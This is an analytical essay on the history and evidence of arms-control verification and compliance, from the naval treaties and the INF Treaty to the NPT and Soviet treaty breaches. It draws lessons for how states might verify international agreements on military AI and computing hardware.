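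It follows that if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, A and B could always reach a deal, however tempting the weapon. A would learn of any cheating at once and would be no worse placed to respond than if it had never signed. This is a strong argument for finding ways to verify compliance without revealing anything else.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in government records from several periods. In the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. Its Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". Ministers worried that France would then stop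 relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

During talks in the 1980s on eliminating intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, in Votkinsk, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of past inspection systems.

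These records show that officials worried about espionage, but they are weaker evidence that the worry decided the outcome. The Soviet side of the 1987 treaty also points to a weakness in the theory. By Coe and Vaynman's account, Soviet leaders accepted inspections partly because they concluded that their generals were hiding incompetence, not strength. Opening the same factories then seemed safe. If the trade-off depends so much on what leaders believe, outsiders may learn how severe it was only after the talks have succeeded or failed.

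### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while a secret programme brought the country close to a bomb. After the war, the United Nations sent inspectors with far wider powers. Iraq still hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

American intelligence agencies concluded that a lack of evidence meant little. Coe and Vaynman report that in 1997, 1999 and 2002 the agencies judged, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing prohibited weapons. In fact, Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to revive them once sanctions ended.

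Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme, though they said Iraq had left questions unanswered. The United States and its allies invaded that month. If an analyst expects a skilled deceiver to leave no traces, an empty warehouse is about as likely whether or not the state is hiding weapons. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so finding more empty warehouses will not change the analyst's mind.

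Iraq's obstruction was just as hard to interpret. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also slept in them. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected him from assassins. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials mostly took his refusals as proof of guilt, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might also be afraid for his life.

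Scholars disagree about whether more intrusive inspections could have prevented the Iraq war. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that no inspection could prove that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman reply that inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that an American survey team did roughly this after the invasion. The comparison is weak, because the survey team worked in a country whose government had fallen. Coe and Vaynman also think that the war would not have happened if inspections had been safe for Saddam. That assumes that Washington would have left a disarmed Saddam in power after years of trying to overthrow him.

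### Weapons that look like civilian machines

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell the weapon from its civilian versions and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the weapon and its civilian versions are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

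| Can observers tell military from civilian? | How widely used? | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | Narrowly | Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Limits checked by satellite, and later by inspectors too |
| With difficulty | Narrowly | Production of nuclear material | Intrusive inspections |
| Easily | Widely | Warships, combat aircraft, armoured vehicles | Limits checked by intelligence services or by restricted inspections |
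| With difficulty | Widely | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since about 1970 | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row the "dead zone". The one agreement they find there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no standing inspection system.

A technology can move between rows. In 1964, talks on freezing missile numbers failed partly because the Soviet Union launched its satellites and its nuclear missiles with the same rockets from the same kind of pad. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had grown larger, and the two governments agreed on missile limits without inspections. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite and repair it can also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, during which Moscow sought to include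 the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, produced no agreement.

The missile case also shows how hard it is to isolate causes. Coe and Vaynman credit the success of the 1970s to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and cite a 1971 estimate in which US intelligence stressed their physical differences. Both changes happened within a few years. The dead zone contains only five cases, and in several of them the governments were also on bad terms or wanted the weapon.

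Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. A system's military purpose would be hidden in its code, and an inspector who read the code might learn about many other weapons and products. They suggest restricting how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them, but admit that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Their forecast goes beyond their data, because they left out technologies such as electricity that merely improve other weapons, and AI is largely of that kind. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are less pessimistic. They agree that a ban on all military AI is unworkable, but think that states might verify narrower limits through intrusive inspections, the visible features of weapons, or restrictions on computing hardware.

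Hardware is the most promising of these because frontier AI needs so much of it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places a large data centre between a missile silo and a fermenter, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The data centre is big and fixed like a silo, and it draws a great deal of power, but as with a fermenter, an outsider cannot see what is being made inside. The same chips could train a medical model one week and a cyber weapon the next. To find out which, inspectors might want records of the chips, the network and the work, but those records could also show them how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks were.

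Whether inspection can replace trust therefore depends on what a government has promised. A cap on the number of large data centres would resemble the old limits on battleships. A rule about what a data centre may train falls in the dead zone, unless a device can confirm the one relevant fact and conceal the rest, as the sensor at Votkinsk did. A pledge to keep humans in military decisions is harder still to verify, because the finished weapon may need only a few chips and no data centre.

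Even a perfect count of chips would measure danger only indirectly. Daley points out that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a training run that stays within a limit might still produce a model the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities after training by computing for longer.

### Three inspections or seven

Even where monitoring is possible, somebody has to decide how much is enough. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect an underground explosion but could not always distinguish it from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In 1960 it suggested 20 visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963 the United States had come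 down to seven, while the Soviet Union was still offering two or three.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) explains the original American figure as a sample of one in five unidentified events. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963), the American negotiator Arthur Dean recalls applying the same ratio in talks with the Soviet deputy foreign minister in late 1962. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year, which would mean 12 visits. The Americans counted more, which would mean up to 20. Dean was by then asking for eight to ten, the range that the Kennedy administration considered sufficient to deter cheating. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

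The deterrence condition can show how three inspections differed from seven. If ten of the 60 tremors in the Soviet figure were secret tests, inspectors who chose sites at random and recognised every test they visited would find at least one test 43% of the time with three visits and 74% of the time with seven. If Moscow stood to gain 10 from secret testing and lose 5 from exposure, Washington needed a 67% chance of detection to deter it, so seven visits were enough and three were not. If Moscow stood to lose 20, Washington needed only 33%, and three visits were enough. If there was only one secret test, the chances of finding it were 5% and 12%, too low in either case. Seismologists could not say how many tests a cheat would need or how much Moscow feared exposure.

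Other obstacles remained besides the number of visits. In April 1963 the Western powers reportedly offered to spread about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper account from the time. The offer failed even though it was close to the Soviet figure. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", a concern that illustrates Coe and Vaynman's security requirement. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing whatever the inspection terms. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

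In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher follows the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and argues that American assumptions about verification got in the way of stable agreements. In Daley's summary of this history, technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. For example, negotiators long argued over whether a cheating state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The physics was sound, but opponents of a ban assumed that such cavities would be easy to dig and hide, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the chance of getting caught.

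A journal article that shares Gallagher's title, *The politics of verification* (1993), is harsher. It accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting uncertainty in American monitoring as a fatal flaw to keep testing. Some of them surely did, but a senator could honestly believe that even a small chance of Soviet cheating was too much. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, made the more useful comparison when he argued that the United States would face greater risks without a treaty than with one. A treaty may still be better than none even if its inspection system misses some violations.

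### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley expects these difficulties to make one another worse in AI. *Proving the Negative* gives the example of an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Each country would have warning of the other's large runs without having to stop its own.

In Daley's view, better monitoring technology can leave less room for agreement. Suppose analysts acquire an AI tool that can spot undeclared runs in the electricity and maintenance records of data centres. The same tool might also infer how often a laboratory runs experiments or which sites do military work, and it could be used on old records years later. A government that fears this will hand over less. The other side then has more doubts about compliance, and its domestic critics demand stricter proof, which requires still more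 intrusive access. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the tool makes detection easier but reduces the access that the inspected state can safely allow.

This mechanism is plausible, but Daley cites no case of it with AI, and technical advances can also help states agree. The Votkinsk sensor did so because its designers limited what it could reveal, and spy satellites did so in the 1970s because they needed no access. The effect of a new tool probably depends on whether the inspected state can control what the tool collects.

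Daley's main remedy, "filterability", would give the inspected state that control. Monitors would collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected state could check what they had collected, kept and passed on. Daley says that whether this can work against a hostile government is conjecture. Filterability also does nothing about what an intelligence service learns by other means.

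A second proposal is for a panel that both sides trust to test these doubts by trying out methods of evasion under agreed assumptions. It would publish how uncertain the results were, but not details that would help a state cheat. This might make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time agreement came close. Daley also wants American and Chinese experts to test monitoring systems before negotiations begin. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

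### "After detection—what?"

The deterrence condition assumes that someone will impose the loss L. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US arms-control agency, questioned this during the test-ban talks. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

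Iklé distinguished between restoring the military balance and punishing the violator. If the injured state only rebuilds what it gave up under the agreement, the violator ends up roughly where it would have been without one. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the formula is then zero, and G ÷ (G + 0) equals 1, so anything short of certain detection would fail to deter. To punish the violator, the injured state has to go further, spending more on defence and risking a faster arms race. A potential cheat may reasonably doubt that voters in the other country will accept this.

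He expected little from anyone else. He thought world opinion was powerless partly because "memory is so short", and that the injured government might rather protect some larger policy than make an issue of a violation it could no longer undo. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, similarly complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to keep the arms-control process alive. This reluctance can be reasonable, because an agreement that one side breaks in minor ways may still restrain that side in others. But a rival that notices this habit will expect to lose less by cheating.

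Roberts found that by 2001 states had built much of the machinery that Iklé thought was missing, including international inspectorates and more carefully targeted sanctions, but had not become much more willing to use it. Countries in the Middle East took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and those in East Asia took little interest in Iraq's. Allies also doubted American evidence after Washington had made accusations it could not substantiate. States could be similarly reluctant to enforce a shared rule on AI, because most of them would not feel threatened by most breaches.

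The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a strong right to inspect can go unused. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a site in another. Three quarters of the organisation's executive council can block the request, and the accused country can still refuse to admit the inspectors. As of 2018, no member had ever requested one, according to NDU Press (2018). Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the suspected violator.

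For AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns of computing trigger inspections automatically, so that no government has to take the diplomatic risk of accusing another. The trigger would have to be very accurate. At the error rates in the 200-site example, it would send inspectors to about ten innocent data centres for every violator, and each visit would expose commercial or military secrets. If inspectors did find a violation, governments would still have to decide whether to punish it.

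## How often states comply, across many agreements

Many arms-control agreements have no inspectors, although the best-known treaties do. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, somebody checks what a state reports about itself. At the second, states report but nobody checks, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about 50, are at the fourth level and provide for no oversight, so an AI pledge that nobody can inspect is fairly ordinary.

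New agreements with verification have become rare. Tefera and colleagues count 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons until it expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The figures come from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. Tefera and colleagues used it during an online event in April 2026, where more than 20 teams spent two days exploring the data, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*. The papers from the event are short and exploratory, and their categories are sometimes loose. For instance, Tefera and colleagues describe the top level as checking by an independent body, but their examples include the SALT agreements of the 1970s, under which the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other with their own satellites.

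Independent checking is unusual. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In treaties between two countries, the parties check each other in 95% of cases. International bodies do slightly less than half of the checking in treaties among more countries, and about a fifth overall. "Verified" therefore usually means that a rival has checked and is satisfied, and other countries may have to trust the rival's report.

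### Do dangerous weapons get closer checks?

*Trust but Quantify* (2026), by Miars, Riley and colleagues, another team from the same event, scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score is a weighted combination of six features. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access each have a weight of 2. Whether a state can delay or refuse inspections or they happen automatically has a weight of 1.5, as does the number of phases of a weapon's life that the checks cover. Miars and colleagues give less weight to the inspectors' independence and to provisions on national technical means because they regard these as supporting arrangements. Their online tool lets users change the weights and see how the ranking changes.

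| Agreement | What it covers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| START I | American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons | 58.69 |
| New START | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran's nuclear programme | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | Observation flights over members' territory | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons | 18.82 |
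| Antarctic Treaty | Military activity in Antarctica | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | Nuclear weapons on the ocean floor | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk weapons. There are many exceptions, so Miars and colleagues conclude that danger alone does not explain how strong verification is, and that the politics of the negotiations explain the outliers better.

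The scores support the first half of that conclusion. START I and the Seabed Treaty both concern nuclear weapons, but their scores differ by 45 points, more than three times the average difference between high-risk and low-risk agreements. Biological weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but the treaty covering them scores about a third as high as START I.

The political half is less well supported, because none of the six features measures politics. Miars and colleagues attribute the highest scores to "political symmetry", meaning Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand checks. But the Iran deal ranks fourth, and in that deal one country accepted inspections under pressure from six others. Simpler explanations also fit some of the low scores. Few governments wanted to keep missiles on the seabed, so they had little reason to pay for inspectors there. Biological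 weapons are in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone, where inspections would reveal too much.

The score also favours treaties between two rivals. One of its six features is provisions on national technical means, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with such means are in two-country treaties. Counting mechanisms also favours detailed agreements. The Antarctic Treaty lets its leading members send observers to any station at any time, yet it scores below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

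The score describes what a treaty permits, and a high score does not mean that states complied or that the treaty lasted. The INF Treaty has the third-highest score in the table and collapsed in 2019. The Iran deal is relevant to AI because it was a political pledge with no legal force. According to *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the negotiators chose that form to avoid a vote in the US Senate. The deal shows that a pledge can come with strict inspections if the parties want them, but the inspections did not keep the United States from withdrawing.

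Sánchez García and colleagues also tested whether strict verification discourages states from ratifying what they have signed. Across the 128 agreements they found no significant relationship, and if anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer states that signed without ratifying. They suspect that domestic politics matters more. Governments may still object to inspectors, but most of that opposition takes effect before the signing. Negotiators usually know what their capitals will refuse and remove it from the text, and governments that still object can decline to sign. The counts are also approximate. The database lists 33 states that signed the Arms Trade Treaty without ratifying it, while current United Nations records list 25.

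### What a compliance rate leaves out

In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments. They reasoned that governments help write the treaties they join, so the treaties tend to suit their interests, and that officials find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reopen the question every time. Chayes and Chayes attributed most failures to comply to vague wording, a lack of money or administrative control, or the time it takes to change course. They therefore preferred clarifying rules and helping governments comply over imposing sanctions, which are expensive and seldom used.

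George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it meant much. They argued that the important measure is a treaty's depth, which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Members of a deeper treaty have more to gain by cheating, so it takes a larger penalty to deter them. If states comply at high rates with treaties that carry no penalty, those treaties probably require little of them.

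Suppose 70 of 100 states already behave as a proposed treaty asks. Those 70 join, along with five others, two of which change their conduct to comply. Of the 75 members, 72 (96%) now comply, but the treaty has changed the behaviour of only two. Comparing the compliance rate of members with that of the 25 non-members (96% against 0%) would therefore greatly overstate the treaty's effect.

Now suppose a stricter treaty requires something that no state does yet. Thirty states join, and 18 of them change their conduct to comply. The compliance rate is only 60%, but the treaty has changed the conduct of nine times as many states as the first one did.

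Published compliance rates also reflect only detected breaches. If the three violators in the first treaty had kept their breaches hidden, its published rate would be 100%.

The choice between these two views matters most when a state has just broken a rule. If a government failed to report an AI incident because the company responsible never told it, sanctions would do little good, and Chayes and Chayes's advice to clarify the rule and build up the government's capacity seems right. If a military removed human approval from its weapons because they won more battles without it, help with compliance would not address the cause. But a government that broke a rule on purpose has good reason to claim that it lacked the information or capacity to comply.

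### Screening and constraint

Outsiders can learn a lot from which states join a treaty, even if the treaty changes almost no state's behavior. Before the first treaty in the example, a state picked at random had a 70% chance of behaving as the treaty requires. Among members the chance is 96%, and among non-members it is zero. Political scientists call this screening, because joining separates the states that were going to behave anyway from the rest. Constraint is the change in conduct that the treaty itself causes.

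Screening works in the example because 25 states stay out. If they had also joined without changing anything, an outsider could learn nothing from membership. This could happen with AI summit declarations. Screening also doesn't ensure that the 70 states will keep complying. They comply because the rule suits them, and they may stop when it no longer does.

The best-known dispute about how to separate the two effects concerns currency restrictions. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) could keep certain restrictions for years under transitional rules, or accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty and promise to give them up. Governments made this choice at different times, so researchers could compare those that had promised with those that had not. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that governments that had accepted Article VIII were less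 likely to restrict payments, and were more likely to comply when other countries in their region did. She thought they kept their promise more out of fear of losing investors' confidence than because of pressure from the IMF.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argued that this comparison overstated the promise's effect. The IMF had encouraged governments to accept Article VIII once they had removed their restrictions and seemed able to manage without them, so the ones that signed were already the most likely to comply. Some of the reasons, such as a finance minister's determination, do not appear in any dataset. Using a statistical model designed to correct for both observed and unobserved differences, von Stein found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

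Simmons and Hopkins (2005) answered von Stein in the same issue of the journal, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They agreed that selection was a real problem but pointed out that evidence of screening does not rule out constraint, because a treaty can do both. They also objected that von Stein's model depended on strong assumptions about the shape of the unobserved differences, and that its estimates might not approach the true values as the data grew. When they instead compared governments that looked alike before some of them signed, they still found an effect.

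Neither method fully solves the problem. Matching similar governments leaves out differences the researcher could not observe, and a model of those differences is reliable only if its assumptions about them are. Currency restrictions were also a favourable case for research, because they are fairly public and many countries faced the same choice. Weapons are harder to study because states hide both their intentions and much of their conduct.

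### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

States' circumstances affect whether they join nuclear treaties. In *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li studied the 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones. States with reasons to want nuclear weapons, such as a history of military conflict, or with the resources to build them were less likely to ratify. States that expected conflict with a nuclear power were more likely to ratify, perhaps because nuclear powers are asked to promise not to use nuclear weapons against a zone's members.

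The same problem complicates the record of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. But many members may never have wanted such weapons, and India, Pakistan and Israel, which built them, never joined.

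A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure statistically. One government may have joined because it had no interest in a bomb. Another may have wanted one but joined under pressure from its allies, then been held back by inspections. In a third country, new leaders may regret their predecessors' signature but fear that expelling the inspectors would reveal their intentions. The treaty constrained only the last two, but all three appear in the data as members without a bomb, and all three will say that they never wanted one. Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six associated membership with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

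Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most serious attempt to get around this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). For each country in each year, they used the country's circumstances to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty by then. They then paired cases that were similar on this and other measures, except that one country had joined and the other had not. In the matched sample, the estimated chance that a country pursued nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

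CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far but does not consider the question settled. Nuclear programmes are secret, so historians disagree about when some of them began and ended, and there are so few that recoding a handful can change the results. Governments that want a bomb also hide the fact, so two countries that look alike in the data may differ in how much they want one. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested for such hidden differences and concluded that only a quite large one would reverse their finding.

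Their result is good evidence that an arms-control treaty can restrain states that would otherwise have been tempted, but much weaker evidence that a promise alone can. NPT membership combines a promise with international inspections, access to civilian nuclear technology and a risk of sanctions or even attack if caught cheating. The estimate measures the combined effect of all these, whereas most AI commitments contain only the promise.

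### What 224 studies found

In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review of the statistical research on treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 studies and pooled the results of the 82 with the better methods. Two of the team, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise the findings for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters and the sea had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour.

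The team also compared complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results. That finding supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom over Chayes and Chayes and fits Iklé's warning that detection deters nobody unless a penalty follows. It also casts doubt on AI agreements that provide only for reporting and regular meetings.

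The security result is weaker evidence than the summary's title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may show no measurable effect only because nobody has studied them rigorously enough. To combine results about matters as different as child labour and weapons, the team converted each into a Z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large it was. A treaty that prevented two nuclear programmes would matter enormously, but its Z-statistic might be low because the data include so few programmes.

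The review also excludes agreements between two countries, so it omits the American–Soviet treaties with the highest verification scores and would not cover a US–China agreement on AI. The selection problem also affects the comparison of design features. Governments may demand oversight where they already distrust one another, in which case treaties with oversight would perform badly because they deal with harder problems. Poirier and Hoffman advise that treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort outside trade and finance, but this evidence does not support so strong a conclusion.

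Oddly, the review found that studies reported larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signature than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiations change how governments think. That would be encouraging for AI diplomacy, which so far consists mostly of talks and declarations. But governments may also sign after they have already decided to change course, and a study that measures from signature would then wrongly attribute the change to the treaty.

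### Which weapons bans lasted

Historical comparisons can include agreements that statistics leave out, such as informal understandings and rules for conduct in war. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They count an attempt as successful if states actually held back, even if only for a time or with some violations.

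In their account, states want to limit a weapon when it seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. Whether the limit lasts depends on how clear it is, whether armies can follow it in practice, whether states can see what others are doing, and how many states have to take part. The weapon's usefulness matters most. States have mostly given up using chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, because they are uniquely powerful. Many of the successful bans cover weapons of little military value, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect.

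A treaty's legal status seems to have made little or no difference. States broke binding rules on poison gas in the First World War, while members of the Australia Group, an informal arrangement begun in 1985, have limited exports that could help others make chemical weapons. Formal verification was not always necessary either, since the 1899 ban on expanding bullets and the 1925 ban on using gas had none. According to Scharre and Lamberth, an army in wartime holds back mainly because it fears its enemy will answer in kind. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use it against armies that could retaliate.

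Simple, complete bans did better than rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. "No gas" is easy to understand and hard to interpret loosely. States tried to bar submarines from attacking merchant ships until the crews were safe, but this required a submarine to give up the concealment that protected it. Governments followed the rule at first, then abandoned it under the pressure of war. Limits on bombing cities failed in a similar way.

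These patterns are plausible but hard to test. The comparison has many explanatory factors and only a modest number of cases, and Scharre and Lamberth already knew whether states had banned a weapon when they judged how horrible it seemed. They concede that a ban on blinding lasers has held even though killing a soldier might seem worse than blinding one. Their list of successes is also open to dispute. It includes the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which 111 states have signed, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined, and Tefera and colleagues note that both Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons. As with the treaty that has 96% compliance, the members behave well, but the states most likely to use the weapon are not members.

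A promise to keep humans in military decisions is much like the failed submarine rules. It permits the weapon but restricts how armies use it, and the restriction could become a serious handicap when an enemy jams communications or attacks faster than a person can respond. Fear of retaliation would do little to deter violations, because an enemy that cannot see whether a human approved a strike does not know when to retaliate.

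Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states restrict weapons and behavior that other states can observe. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones choose their own targets, much as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how uncrewed warships should behave near other vessels, while leaving each navy free to program its ships as it liked. The rule for ships seems achievable because navies would give up very little. The ban on small armed drones would be much easier to check than a promise about software. But armies have come to depend on such drones since 2022, and by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, states rarely give up a weapon that useful.

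## The Soviet, Russian and American arms-control records

The United States and the Soviet Union, later succeeded by Russia, have the longest record of arms-control commitments between any two countries. They broke some of these commitments in secret, withdrew openly from some, let one lapse and carried out others. How a commitment ends matters when judging a promise about AI, because partners usually have time to prepare for an open withdrawal but not for a secret breach.

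### Three breaches in secret

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. Soviet leaders then expanded their weapons programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American officials did not, but they had little idea how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the programme had existed.

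Moscow faced very few consequences. Washington and London had raised the matter privately in 1990, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev while they needed his agreement on other issues, much as Iklé had predicted thirty years earlier. A 1992 arrangement for mutual visits broke down before Western experts could enter Russia's military laboratories. The US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and still has it. Its public evidence is thin. It mentions renovations at a military institute that once weaponised viruses, a law against disclosing the old programme, and Russian declarations with "nothing new to declare".

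The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 by building a radar, which is much harder to hide than a laboratory. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland might help to run a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States replied that it would conclude no new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020), a review of 35 years of American findings by a senior State Department official of the time, reports that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze eventually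 conceded "a clear violation" and that by 1991 the Soviets had begun to take the radar down.

Ford credits American pressure for this. Gorbachev also wanted better relations and a smaller military budget, so he was already moving in that direction. Later Russian accounts attribute the choice of site largely to cost, since a permitted site in the far north would have been harder to build on. If these accounts are right, the Soviet Union broke a major treaty largely to save money on construction.

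The third breach was of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By Ford's account, Russia was by 2004 open about wanting to end or change the treaty, and it probably began secret work on a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, at about that time. Flight tests started in 2008. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so American intelligence agencies had to assess the missile from a distance.

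Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a country to test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Neither kind of test looked like a violation by itself. The United States first raised the issue with Moscow in May 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied the accusation, finished developing the missile and deployed several battalions of it.

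The United States then left the INF Treaty in August 2019, calling this a remedy for the Russian breach. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, critics point out that the withdrawal legally freed Russia to deploy more of the missiles. The withdrawal also freed the United States, which 16 days later tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

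### Open exits

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japanese naval officers came to resent the ratio. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and in 1937, after the limits had ended, it began building the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever made. Japan hid the ship's size, but its rivals had known since 1934 that it no longer accepted the limits.

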